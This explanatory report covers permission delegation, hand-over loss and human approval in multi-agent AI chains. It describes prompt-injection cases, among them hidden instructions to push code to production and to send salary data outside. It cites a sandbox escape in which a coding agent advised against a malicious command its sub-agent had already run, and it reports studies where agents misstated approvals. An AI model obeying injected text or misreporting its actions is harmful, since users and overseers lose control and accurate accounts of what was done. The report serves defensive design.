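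### Six types of delegation

Restricting an agent to certain tables is only one way to limit its permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) distinguishes six types of delegation, which can be combined. The examples here apply them to the sales director's company.

| Type | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The analysis agent may read all 40 tables |
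| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources | A query agent may read two tables |
| Conditional | Authority while a condition holds | The agent may read costs only from the company network |
| Temporal | Authority for a set period | The permission ends at 6 p.m. |
| Limited in depth | Authority that agents may pass on a fixed number of times | The analysis agent may delegate, but its query agents may not |
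| Group | Authority that several people must approve | Two of three finance managers must agree before an agent reads the payroll |

Ibrahim and Li store delegations as relations in a graph instead of writing them into tokens, so the rules can change while agents are running. In their example, a developer named Alice delegates to a planning agent until midnight. The planner lets one sub-agent read documents and another write to the code repository. If a document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to production, the reading agent may try to follow it, but the system will block the push.

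They prove that their system allows an agent to act only if an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who has the permission, and the agent has an active session in the part of the company that the resource belongs to.

The proof does not establish the subset rule, because it does not require the agents in the middle of the chain to have a session. This is arguably an advantage. Under the subset rule, the analysis agent must have access to six tables to pass that access on, although it never queries them. The agent that exchanges messages with all the others therefore also has the widest access. Under Ibrahim and Li's conditions, the analysis agent could do without access to the tables, and the director's permissions would still limit the query agents.

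The extra checks take little time. In tests with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. Average times rose more than the median, to as much as 2.2 times those of the same system without agents. The tests used short chains. The core model leaves out depth limits and group approval, although Ibrahim and Li describe how to add them.

### Harmless permissions that leak data together

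Suppose the query agent for costs may read suppliers' prices, and the chart agent may use an outside charting service. Both permissions are reasonable. But if the analysis agent copies the prices into its brief for the chart agent, and the chart agent sends them to the service, the prices leave the company without any agent exceeding its permissions. Giving the two permissions to different agents doesn't prevent this, because agents pass data to each other in their briefs.

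Muruaga's answer is to add forbidden combinations to the permissions. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources *R*, the types of action *A*, the classes of data *D* and the forbidden pairs of actions *X*. At a hand-over, the software combines the parent's scope with the scope set for the sub-agent's role:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Each hand-over can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. The software also keeps a history of actions for the whole session, so it would detect an agent trying to send something out after another had read confidential prices. When agents run in parallel, the software has to check their actions one at a time, or two agents could each carry out half of a forbidden pair of actions at the same moment.

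To test this without relying on a model's good behaviour, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run. Between 75% and 100% of attempts to steal data succeeded without the protection, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it. In a separate set of 544 data theft cases, the protection cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, but removing a single forbidden pair from the list raised it to 39.9%. A company would have to identify every dangerous combination in advance, although three to nine pairs per field were enough in these tests. The system also does not detect an attacker who reads the data in one session and sends it in another.

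The protection also blocks some legitimate work. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% of their tasks without it. With it, the rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the riskier actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. The checks add negligible delay, taking 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases.

Muruaga also ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hand-overs, and the software made the expected decision in all of them, which confirms that it follows its own rules. None of these studies measures how well an orchestrator and its sub-agents do real company work when each has only the permissions it needs.

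### Who decides what a sub-task needs

The worked example assumed that the analysis needs six tables. Someone has to choose those tables before the analysis starts, but it often becomes clear only during the work which tables are needed. If margin fell because customers returned more goods, the answer is in a seventh table. The director is allowed to read that table, but the narrowed agents aren't, so narrowing can lead to a wrong answer in the same way as user pass-through.

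When people configure an agent beforehand, the team that owns it can choose its permissions. For example, the team that owns the discount query agent knows where the company records discounts. Muruaga relies on roles defined in this way. A spawned agent with a newly invented task has no such role, so the orchestrator is the obvious choice to set its permissions. But the orchestrator is run by a model, and a hidden instruction that misleads it about the task could also mislead it about the permissions.

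Suresh and Gao have people write the policy. They contrast this with Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy while the agent is running. Their approach makes people responsible for getting the policy right, and they acknowledge that their software cannot make up for one that allows too much. Excess permissions are also harder to notice than missing ones, because an agent with too many works normally until something goes wrong, while one with too few fails and someone complains.

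The subset rule limits the harm from a bad choice, whoever makes it. A misled analysis agent can give its query agents access to more of its tables than they need, but not to tables it can't access itself. It therefore makes sense for people to set an outer limit that no agent can change, and for the orchestrator to narrow permissions further within it. If the director's agents can read only the sales and cost data, a poor choice by the orchestrator may expose sales and cost tables that the task doesn't require, but not payroll data. The agents also need a way to request the seventh table.

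### The treasury report

A permission describes what an agent may do, but not why. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, illustrates this with an imagined bank. Its author works on the Agent Identity Protocol, the scheme in Prakash's paper, and so has an interest in finding existing permission systems inadequate.

A planning agent in the bank's treasury is allowed to read liquidity projections, which forecast the bank's available cash. It writes a daily summary for senior finance staff. A second agent draws the charts and a third reviews the text. The chart agent doesn't need the figures for individual accounts, and the reviewing agent doesn't need the model behind the projections. Unless something narrows their access, each may still receive information it doesn't need.

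Narrower tokens would stop the chart agent from opening the account data itself, but they would not stop the planning agent from pasting that data into the brief. O'Reilly uses the term "ghost permissions" for access that an agent has in practice although no system granted it. To prevent such access, the bank would also have to control what goes into the briefs, for example by sending the chart agent only totals.

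The article then compares two authorisations that involve the same agent and data but carry very different risks. One allows the agent to read a report to summarise the bank's position for the finance chief. The other allows it to read the same report and send selected figures to an outside charting service.

This example is weaker than it appears, because the second authorisation includes an extra action. A system that forbids sending data out after reading the report could distinguish the two without any information about their purposes. The objection is stronger when the actions are identical. A senior manager might ask for the projections to prepare for a board meeting, or to decide whether to sell their own shares in the bank. The agent would read the same tables and return the same answer, so no permission could allow one request and block the other. But the same is true when the manager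 opens the report without an agent, and banks handle that with conduct rules and later checks.

Several of the new schemes try to include the purpose. In Suresh and Gao's system, every request includes an intent from a list that people approved, but the agent's model supplies it, so they do not treat it as trustworthy. In Muruaga's system, the person declares the task's objective, resources and types of action before the session starts, and no agent can change these later. This cut the success rate of attacks that delete things from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that change things from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks in the whole test that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, most often creating a calendar entry. Declaring a purpose therefore helps most when the harmful action is of a different type from the work the person asked for.

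### What companies can use now

Token exchange, including the nested actor fields, has been an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard since 2020. Vendors already offer it for agents. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* shows a token that names two agents in a chain, and WSO2's *token exchange for agents* also covers one agent handing a task to another. Both vendors emphasise the audit trail this creates. Biscuits have open-source libraries for several programming languages, but agents can use them only with databases and business applications that support the format.

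The administrator's version of Snowflake's permission ceiling became generally available on 3 September 2026, according to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026). The version for users followed on 14 September.

Standard rules for narrowing permissions along a chain exist only as drafts. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft is not a sign of agreement. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) would let each agent pass on only a policy at least as restrictive as its own. Another IETF draft would let software that holds an OAuth token create more restricted tokens from it, much as holders of Macaroons can. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, who include staff of Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, propose ways to preserve a chain of actors and check that it is genuine. The June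 version expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it. The systems of Muruaga, of Suresh and Gao, and of Ibrahim and Li are research software.

The field may not have settled on narrowing, even though these proposals have a lot in common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that the agreement comes from a small number of early sources.

A company can narrow permissions without waiting for the drafts. Its authorisation server can issue each sub-agent a separate, short-lived token with only the permissions its part of the task needs, and a limit on permissions in the database can reduce the damage when someone gives a token too many. The company has to write the policy for both and make sure its agents can't find a more powerful token elsewhere.

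## How a request and its answer change along the chain

Every agent in the sales director's chain can stay within its permissions and the director can still get an answer to a different question, or one that leaves out the most important part. For example, a query agent whose token limits it to two tables can still run the wrong query on them.

### What the sales director's chain can lose

Suppose the director told the analysis agent earlier in the conversation to ignore a one-off clearance sale to a large customer. Suppose also that by "margin" the director means contribution margin, which subtracts delivery and selling costs as well as the cost of the goods, because the company's monthly report uses that figure. The chain could then go wrong in five places.

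| Step | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis agent interprets the request | It takes "margin" to mean gross margin | No agent looks at delivery costs |
| The analysis agent briefs the discount agent | It leaves out the instruction about the clearance sale | The sale pushes up the average discount |
| The discount agent reports | It gives an average of 8% but does not mention that a tenth of the orders had no discount recorded | A rough estimate looks exact |
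| The cost agent reports | It writes "costs were stable", although its query for one of three warehouses failed | The director believes the figure covers the whole region |
| The chart agent draws a chart | The title is "Discounts, northern region", but the data include only paid invoices | The director can't see the filter |

The first two rows show meaning lost as the request passes from the director down to the sub-agents, and the other three show it lost as the answer comes back.

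Who could find a mistake depends on whether it happened on the way down the chain or on the way up. The instruction about the clearance sale is still in the director's conversation, so anyone who compared the conversation with the brief would see that the instruction was left out of the brief. The failed query appears only in the cost agent's context, which the analysis agent never receives. But a mistake on the way down is harder to find by checking a sub-agent's work. The discount agent answered its brief correctly, so a reviewer who had only the brief would find no fault with the answer.

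### Four hand-overs at 95%

A qualifier is a word or condition that limits a statement, such as "provisional" or "without the clearance sale". To reach the title of the chart, the director's qualifier has to survive four hand-overs: to the discount agent, back with the result, on to the chart agent, and back with the chart. Suppose each hand-over keeps it with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and no agent ever restores it. It then reaches the end with probability

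0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so almost one qualifier in five disappears, although each hand-over seems reliable.

The assumptions don't fit this chain very well. The analysis agent takes part in all four hand-overs and still has the director's original message, so it could put the qualifier back when it briefs the chart agent. If each hand-over keeps the qualifier 95% of the time and restores a missing qualifier 50% of the time, the probability that it is present goes from *q* before a hand-over to 0.95*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) afterwards. After four hand-overs, the probability is about 0.91.

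Losses can also share a cause. If agents mostly drop vague qualifiers, a qualifier clear enough to survive the first hand-over will probably survive the rest. An analysis agent that has lost the detail about the clearance sale will probably leave it out of all three briefs. The three query agents' results would then be consistent with each other, and the director might trust them for that reason.

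### A discount that nobody had approved

Ma and colleagues use one of their simulated workflows to test how a single fact changes along a chain of agents. A customer wants an 18% discount on a contract renewal. In a meeting, a finance manager is personally inclined to support it, but only a pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. Only the first agent sees the meeting transcript, which it summarises. Other agents use the summary to update the customer record, adjust the sales forecast and draft an email to the customer. A sales agent then sends the email, edits it or holds it back.

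The researchers ran the workflow 150 times, with ten models and five versions of the set-up. The sales agent emailed the customer in 100 of those runs. In 38 of the 100, the email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval.

As in the delegation test, a model judged the results, this time document by document.

| Document | Misstates how certain the manager was | Misstates whether there was a decision | Misstates the scope of the request |
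|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| Customer record | 55% | 29% | 3% |
| Sales forecast | 54% | 25% | 1% |
| Email draft | 37% | 22% | 2% |
| Email sent | 36% | 25% | 3% |

The rate of loss varied with the detail and the step. The first summary nearly always omitted that this was only a manager's personal view, but it never changed the scope. It almost always preserved the decision status, which first changed in the customer record in 41 runs, more than in any other document. The record's status field had four fixed values, none of which could express that one manager was in favour and the committee had not been asked. Its notes field rejected anything over 200 characters. The form the agent had to fill in therefore caused much of the error.

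The errors also leaned towards commitment. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the customer record with a summary that contradicted it. The agent chose the version closer to a commitment in 41 runs and the more cautious one in nine, and it never pointed out the contradiction.

Later steps in a chain can correct errors. Ma and colleagues count 96 runs in which incorrect information appeared at a hand-over, though they evidently don't count every lost sign of doubt. Later steps caught the incorrect information in 60 of those runs before it reached the customer. In 35 of the 60, this happened when the sales agent decided whether to send, edit or hold the email, so a chain without that step would have had far less protection. The result also varied by model: DeepSeek V3.2 sent a wrong email in nine of its 15 runs and Grok 4.3 in one.

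The researchers then strengthened the check before sending, so that the sales agent would not describe an unfinished approval as complete. In 20 new runs, all 20 emails went out and three were still wrong. This may be an improvement, but the new runs again used only GPT-5.6 Sol, and the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. After the researchers repaired four other workflows, including the one that disclosed restricted fields, none failed in 20 runs each. In the sales workflow, some documents still described an unapproved discount as approved, and in other cases an out-of-date summary replaced an approval that the company had given. Ma and colleagues conclude that the chain needs one authoritative, versioned record of the decision, against which agents check every other document.

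### Conditions that lose their force

A qualifier can remain in the text and still have no effect on what the next agent does. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, although the security team has not yet approved it. A reviewer agent notices the missing approval. The hand-over mentions it but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent sends the summary.

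The experiment consisted of 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each, the reviewer had correctly identified the condition, a model then wrote the hand-over in a particular style, and an executor agent chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the hand-over kept the reviewer's condition unchanged, the executor never took a forbidden action.

| Style of hand-over | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action taken |
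|---|---|---|
| Condition passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised through several steps | 97% | 32% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 77% | 61% |

These rates are not estimates for ordinary work. The researchers chose styles they expected to weaken the condition, and one model wrote the whole multi-step sequence in a single response. The executor also had instructions to treat the hand-over as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. But the test does identify a dangerous kind of rewording that a search for the word "approval" in the hand-over would not find.

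*AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives a better idea of how often an orchestrator leaves out information that a sub-agent needs. In this test, models build AI agents, and an orchestrator delegates the coding to a sub-agent that receives only what the orchestrator writes. In 29 of 292 builds (10%), the orchestrator had a detail that the work depended on, such as the name of a data field, but left it out of every brief. The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes details that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code. Most of the affected builds were tools for reviewing compliance. These averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the other compliance builds, though they may also have been harder in other ways.

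### Wrong additions and missing failures

Orchestrators also add things that the person never said. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by asking for lists of facts, such as the years books were published. Each model worked either as a single agent with web search or as an orchestrator that could search only through sub-agents. The two arrangements did about equally well on facts from before the models' training ended. On more recent facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the orchestrators 64% to 66%.

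One question was about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026. GPT-5 did not know the book, so it asked its sub-agent for the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was right for the song but wrong for the user's question. When GPT-5 specified what kind of work a recent title was, it was right in at most 6% of its briefs to sub-agents, compared with 63% of its own searches as a single agent. A single agent sees the search results and can notice a bad guess, whereas the orchestrator sees only the sub-agent's answer.

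The same study also found evidence that information is lost when sub-agents report back to the orchestrator. Websites often blocked the agents from opening a page. Single agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, while orchestrators answered 52% to 54% correctly. This is probably because the sub-agent's report usually left out which page had failed, so the orchestrator sent another sub-agent to the same page. All four models date from 2025, and current ones may well write better briefs and reports.

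### Sources the agent could not open

Since 2 September 2026, Snowflake's agents have by default continued without any tools the user is not permitted to use. Before then, a single missing permission could make an agent reject the whole request, even when it could have answered with its other tools. Snowflake made the change so that one agent can serve staff with different permissions, and a partial answer is often better than none. But users now have to notice when an answer is partial, and Snowflake does not always warn them.

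| What the user's role cannot access | What the agent does | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A document search, a semantic view, an MCP connection or a skill (a stored set of instructions) | Continues without it | The user of Snowflake's chat product, the program that called the agent, and administrators who read the log |
| A custom function or stored procedure | Tries it, fails and continues | The agent, which may or may not mention it |
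| Another agent whose tools it borrows | Skips that agent's tools | Nobody receives a warning |

The last row could matter a lot for an agent that gets most of its tools from other agents. Snowflake describes the skip as silent. If the director lacked access to the finance team's agent, the analysis agent would not receive that agent's tools, but its answer would still look complete.

When there is a warning, it names the source, but according to Snowflake's *Inaccessible tool handling*, the wording is the same whether the source doesn't exist or the user isn't allowed to see it. The director therefore can't tell whether to request access or report a broken setting.

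In a longer chain, the warning also has to pass through more steps to reach the user. Glean's *Snowflake Cortex Agent tool* lets an agent in Glean, a workplace search product, ask a Snowflake agent a question and use the reply to build its own answer. Snowflake sends its warning to the program that made the call, and a program written to look for the old error message will miss it. Even if the program detects the warning, the user will see it only if the Glean agent includes it in the answer.

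A company can restore the refusal, but only for each agent separately, because no setting covers the whole account. Restoring it makes sense for agents whose figures go into financial accounts or board papers.

An orchestrator can be wrong about actions as well as data. The security company PromptArmor gives an example in *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, its account of a flaw that Snowflake fixed in February 2026. A coding agent advised its user not to run a malicious command that one of its sub-agents had already run. Software that runs the tools has a record of every command, so a product could attach a list of completed actions to the final answer instead of relying on each agent to report them.

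### Fuller briefs and reports

Putting more into each hand-over can prevent forbidden actions, and most of the effect seems to come from a short, explicit prohibition. Sun and colleagues took 64 weakened hand-overs and added back the full condition, which said that the agent must stop, what was missing, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to 0%. Leaving out the instruction to stop raised the rate to 7%, but leaving out any one of the other three parts made no difference.

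Telling the executor to check for authorisation before acting, without changing the hand-overs, also cut forbidden actions to 1.6%. For the executor's own action, this works almost as well as changing the hand-overs, but any other agent that receives the same hand-over still gets the weakened condition.

Adding detail to a record doesn't always prevent errors. When Ma and colleagues added fields about the approver to the customer record, the number of wrong emails rose from nine in 30 runs to 12. The difference could be chance, but they suspect agents treat a completed approval field as proof that someone checked. When agents had to ask the approver, they got a reply in almost every run, but seven wrong emails still went out. A rule to prefer the more cautious version when documents conflicted worked better. With the rule, five of the 21 emails sent were wrong, compared with nine of 21 without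 it.

The easiest way to improve the director's chain would be to copy the director's own words into every brief, below the orchestrator's instructions. This would add a few lines, and the discount agent would at least receive the sentence about the clearance sale. A fork would also receive that sentence, but its context would be much longer.

Improving the reports that sub-agents send back is harder to do with instructions alone. Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report every page they could not open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73% to 64%. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues against using written explanations and confidence scores to pass on doubt, and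 proposes attaching a representation of the model's internal state to each hand-over instead. This might help the next agent, but the director couldn't read the representation.

Software can report some failures without the model's help. It could automatically add to the cost agent's report that the query for the third warehouse returned an error. But it would detect that a tenth of the orders lacked a recorded discount only if someone had written a check for missing values.

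### Shared definitions and visible queries

A query that runs without error can still calculate the wrong thing. *AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "silent semantic error" and addresses it by storing the company's definitions in one place outside the agents. The definitions cover what each metric means, how to calculate it, when it applies and which columns hold the data. The agent first writes a plan that refers to these definitions, and software runs the query only if the plan is consistent with them. If the request is unclear or the data can't support it, the agent can ask for clarification or decline.

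On two public datasets, about world development and air quality, the system answered 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 55% for the best existing method. The system also runs practice tasks that it generates and corrects its definitions before it answers real requests, so the definitions alone may not account for the whole gain. But they do supply missing information. In a set of retail tasks that Pan and colleagues examined, the agent needed 46 business concepts that the database's structure did not contain.

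With shared definitions, all of the director's agents would calculate gross margin the same way, but the analysis agent would still not know that the director meant contribution margin. If the company has defined both, the agent should ask which one the director wants, or at least name its choice in the first line of the answer. A company avoids this problem if it has only one definition of "margin" and the director uses the word that way.

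Showing the query with the chart lets someone check what the agent calculated. Uber's Finch already returns details of its query. Since April 2026, Snowflake's agents have also put the SQL they generate in a separate field of the response, according to Snowflake's *Improved SQL generation in Cortex Agents* (2026). A program can therefore display the SQL without searching through the text.

Most sales directors don't read SQL, though, and the margin question produced twelve queries. A caption would be more useful to the director: "Gross margin; paid invoices only; clearance sale included; July to September." Software should generate it from the queries, since a caption written by the chart agent could omit the same filter that the title omitted. A link can give analysts the full queries, which would reveal the missing invoices and the wrong kind of margin, but not that the agents failed to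 account for returned goods, because no agent wrote a query about them.

### Delegating only what someone can check

In *How agents can delegate better* (2026), Tomasev (Google DeepMind) and Yadav (Google Cloud) recommend that orchestrators choose sub-tasks by whether someone can verify the result. Under "contract-first decomposition", the orchestrator keeps splitting a task until each part is simple enough to check reliably. They say a person's time is best spent on the parts that can't be made that simple. They present this as a principle and report no test of it.

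This approach suits parts of the director's question. An analyst can compare total discounts in the northern region with the finance team's published figure. An agent can also partly check the claim that discounts caused most of the fall by recalculating the margin with last year's discounts and seeing how much of the fall disappears. But no calculation can establish that discounts, costs and product mix were the right explanations to investigate. Someone who knows the region has to judge that, ideally before the query agents start.

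Tomasev and Yadav also warn that today's agents tend to accept any task that doesn't break a rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass unquestioned through a long chain. They want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person. Some products make asking the user difficult. Most sub-agents in Claude Code, for example, have no tool for it. Tomasev and Yadav also acknowledge that frequent questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

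For confidential data, they suggest cryptographic proofs, which can show that a sub-agent performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could confirm that the cost agent calculated gross margin correctly even though the director wanted a different margin. Another model can also check the work, but the verifier in tests by Sourati and colleagues was too lenient. Any person or agent who checks the work needs the director's original words as well as the brief.

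## What a person's approval covers

The sales director typed one question, and the chain produced twelve queries, two charts and a summary. Even if every brief had kept the director's exact meaning, the director would not have seen the queries before they ran. Whether the director approved them depends on what a person approves by asking a question.

### Goal, plan, action or class of actions

A person can approve a goal, a plan, a single action or a class of future actions. The table applies each kind of approval to the fifteen outputs in the director's chain.

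| What the director approves | Example | Outputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find out why margin fell | All fifteen, but only in the sense that they serve the goal |
| A plan | Check discounts, costs and product mix, then draw two charts | All fifteen, provided the agents keep to the plan |
| A single action | The discount agent's third query | One |
| A class of actions | Any read-only query on the sales and cost tables | The twelve queries, and any number of later ones |

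The director approved a goal by asking the question. That gives very little guidance on which actions the director would approve, because many could serve the goal. A query on factory wages might help explain the margin, but the director may not have wanted an agent to look through colleagues' pay.

Approving a plan rules out some of these actions. An agent that notices a rise in returned goods also has to ask for approval again or leave it alone. The director still hasn't seen a query, so a plan to "check discounts" covers a query whether its filter is right or wrong.

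Approving a class of actions is the standing authorisation described earlier, and it's the only one of the four that still applies after the question is answered. The director might approve read-only queries to get one answer about margin. Unless someone had limited that approval to the director's own requests, an agent could rely on it next month to answer someone else's question.

People can also give a broader approval than they realise. In Claude Code's auto mode, a developer who agrees to one workflow also agrees to all later ones. In the invoice example, the accountant approved a goal and the colleague approved a class of corrections, but nobody approved the specific correction that was made.

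### From "triage these tickets" to enforceable limits

A manager who tells an agent to "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, but software can't check an action against it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses this request to show the need for an "authorization envelope", a structured statement of the operations, objects, recipients, period and depth of delegation that the task allows.

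| Part | What the manager left open | A limit that software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | May the agent close duplicates or answer customers? | Read tickets, set their priority, assign them to a team |
| Objects | Which tickets are "these"? | The 140 tickets now open in the support queue |
| Recipients | Who may receive customers' details? | The support and billing teams |
| Time | When does the job end? | 6 p.m. today |
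| Depth | May sub-agents delegate further? | No |

Ordinary OAuth permissions don't contain most of this. A permission such as `files.read` allows a kind of access, but it doesn't identify the relevant documents or expire when the task is complete. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include the details of a particular transaction, but someone still has to work them out from the manager's three words.

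Turning a request into limits involves judgment. In an example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The resulting limits allow a payment of up to $1,500, a figure the user never mentioned, and a sub-agent finds a flight for $847. A $1,400 flight would also pass the check, so the limit prevents a very expensive mistake but doesn't ensure that the agent books the cheapest flight.

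South suggests that the person could approve the request while an AI system translates it into rules for software to enforce. The person would then not have approved the rules themselves, so it would be better to show them those rules and ask for their approval. It is reasonable to ask someone to read five short lines before an agent works through 140 tickets, but probably too much to ask for every question to a data agent.

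Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, keeps separate signed records of what the user asked for (the "Intent Mandate") and of the approval of a specific purchase (the "Cart Mandate"). For tasks that the user authorised in advance, the agent may create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The Cart Mandate then contains no new human decision, so the protection depends on how precise the user's original instruction was.

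### Asking before every action

The best argument for approving each action is that the person knows what they are approving. Someone who approves a tool or an account at the start doesn't yet know which calls the agent will make. At PocketOS, a prompt would have shown the founder the deletion command before it ran. Prompts are most valuable before actions that nobody can undo.

People who see too many prompts stop reading them, which is an objection to requiring approval for every call. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to "Reallocate budget to maximize click-through rate." The agent pauses campaigns, changes bids and moves money in hundreds of calls within seconds. Approving 300 calls at five seconds each would take the analyst 25 minutes, and long before the end they would probably be clicking "approve" without reading. The log would show 300 human approvals, making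 the work look better supervised than it was.

South argues this from the example and does not measure it. Some evidence comes from coding, where people are used to watching an agent work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites research, mostly on other kinds of software, in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and did not always understand the requests they saw. The study also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but interrupt the agent more often too. They may be replacing approval of each action with general supervision rather than ceasing to pay attention.

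*SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real coding sessions and finds that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Far more often, they let the agent finish and then sent a correction, which happened after about 46% of prompts. Overall, users interrupted or corrected the agent on 50.2% of prompts, so they were clearly paying some attention, but most of their control came after the work was done. This works well for code, because a developer can restore an earlier version, but much less well for refunds and emails to customers.

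None of these figures measures how carefully people read a request before approving it. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, researchers have studied code review and permission prompts separately, so they can't yet tell whether developers who check code thoroughly are equally thorough when they approve actions.

Reading a prompt carefully only helps if the person can judge the action. The sales director can't read SQL, so approving twelve prompts containing queries would give the director no control over what the agent does. *Authorization Architectures* recommends that a prompt show the operation, its target and exact inputs, the kind of data involved, the authority the agent is using, and the sources that led to the request. It should also offer options besides yes and no, such as approving once, narrowing the permission or editing the inputs. In a chain of agents, the sources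 may matter most. An employee might approve an €80 refund that a billing agent proposes, but hesitate on seeing that the only evidence for it is the customer's own message.

### Limits set in advance

For the advertising budget, South would replace the prompts with limits on how much the agent may spend and which campaigns it may change. The analyst would decide on the limits once, and the advertising platform would enforce them however many calls it received.

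Limits allow every action that falls within them, including bad ones. An agent that the analyst asked to get clicks could stay within budget and move all the money to adverts with misleading headlines, which attract clicks but no sales. As with narrowed permissions, someone also has to predict what the task will need, and an analyst who finds the limits too tight may loosen them permanently.

Limits are still the best option for fast work, because a person can't make hundreds of decisions in a few seconds. Limits work best on quantities that software can count, such as money, messages or deleted records.

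### Prompts only for risky steps

Another approach is to ask a person for approval only when a mistake would do serious harm. *Authorization Architectures* proposes three levels. Low-risk reads go ahead with narrow permissions and a log entry. For medium-risk operations, the system that holds the data must check the request. Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions and software releases need a person's approval.

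Under this scheme, the director would see no prompts, which seems right for a chain that only reads data and draws charts. The refund chain would produce one prompt, before the payment. If a trigger started that chain at night, the refund would have to wait until morning.

Databricks uses a simple version of this approach. Its Supervisor Agent always asks the user before it sends a search to the public web. For its other sub-agents, Databricks instead lists the permissions that users need. This fixed rule is easy to understand, but its prompts don't closely match the risk. Twenty harmless searches for market research would produce twenty prompts, while a connection to an outside MCP server requires a permission rather than a prompt, even though it could also carry company data out.

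A system could instead calculate the risk of each call from the data involved, the influence of untrusted text and any unusual behaviour. *Authorization Architectures* discusses such scores but says absolute prohibitions should apply whatever the score. It also describes choosing the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem. Too many lead people to approve mechanically, while with too few, a prompt may come only after an irreversible step.

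Chains of sub-agents make risk harder to judge because steps that are harmless on their own can together leak data, as with the supplier prices that reached an outside charting service. An approval prompt for the second step therefore needs to mention the first.

### A fresh check at each privileged action

Software can also recheck the agent's authority immediately before each privileged action, without asking anyone, because that authority can become outdated during a long task. If the manager cancels the ticket job at 3 p.m. but the agent's token is valid until 6, the agent could continue unless the software checks the task as well as the token. The same problem occurs if a ticket becomes confidential halfway through, or if the action made sense as the first step but not as the fiftieth.

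*Authorization Architectures* describes one such check. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary, but the check blocks it because the task allows only reading the calendar, so the software does not need to recognise the instruction as an attack. The user then sees the blocked action and can confirm the block, approve the action once or narrow the permission. Showing people a few blocked actions is a much better use of their attention than showing them every request.

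How well the check works depends on where it runs. Software close to the model has information about the task, but a sub-agent might bypass it by calling the email service another way. The email service can't be bypassed like that, but it may receive only a valid token and an outside address. It would then have to block every email to outsiders or allow this one too. The paper therefore recommends checks in several places, which adds work and some delay.

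A fresh check also compares the action only with the limits on record. If those limits allow a $1,400 flight, repeating the check won't stop it. If a person does each check instead of software, the fatigue returns, and people tend to choose "remember my approval", which turns approval of one action into approval of a class of actions.

### Five permitted payments that broke a shared limit

A company can have rules about totals as well as about individual actions. A chain of agents can break a rule about totals even if each of its actions is acceptable on its own. Ma and colleagues tested this in the compensation workflow of their simulated companies.

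One customer, played by another model, contacts a company five times in twelve days. Five different agents handle the contacts, one each for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent may pay the customer up to $20 without approval, and a finance agent reviews larger amounts. The employee handbook also sets a cap of $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces it. The customer asks each agent for compensation and doesn't bring up the earlier payments.

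In 47 of 60 runs (78%), several agents together exceeded the cap even though each stayed within its own limit. Five of the ten models exceeded it in all six of their runs.

| Agents paying | Payment | Within the $20 limit? | Total after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | $15, $20 and $5 | Yes | $40 |
| Billing | $10 | Yes | $50 |
| Service recovery | $15 | Yes | $65 |

If *n* agents may each pay up to *L*, their total can reach *n* × *L*, which here is 5 × $20 = $100. To keep the total within *C*, the company would have to set *L* at *C*/*n*, which here is $40/5 = $8. But then no agent could give a customer $15 for a serious problem, even if the other agents had paid nothing. The problem is worse when an orchestrator can create agents as it goes, because the company doesn't know *n* in advance. With twenty agents, *L* would have to be $2.

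Replacing the individual limits with human approval wouldn't solve this. An employee who sees a request for $15 and a limit of $20 has no reason to refuse, and five employees could between them approve all five payments. The approval prompt would at least have to show the running total and the cap on it.

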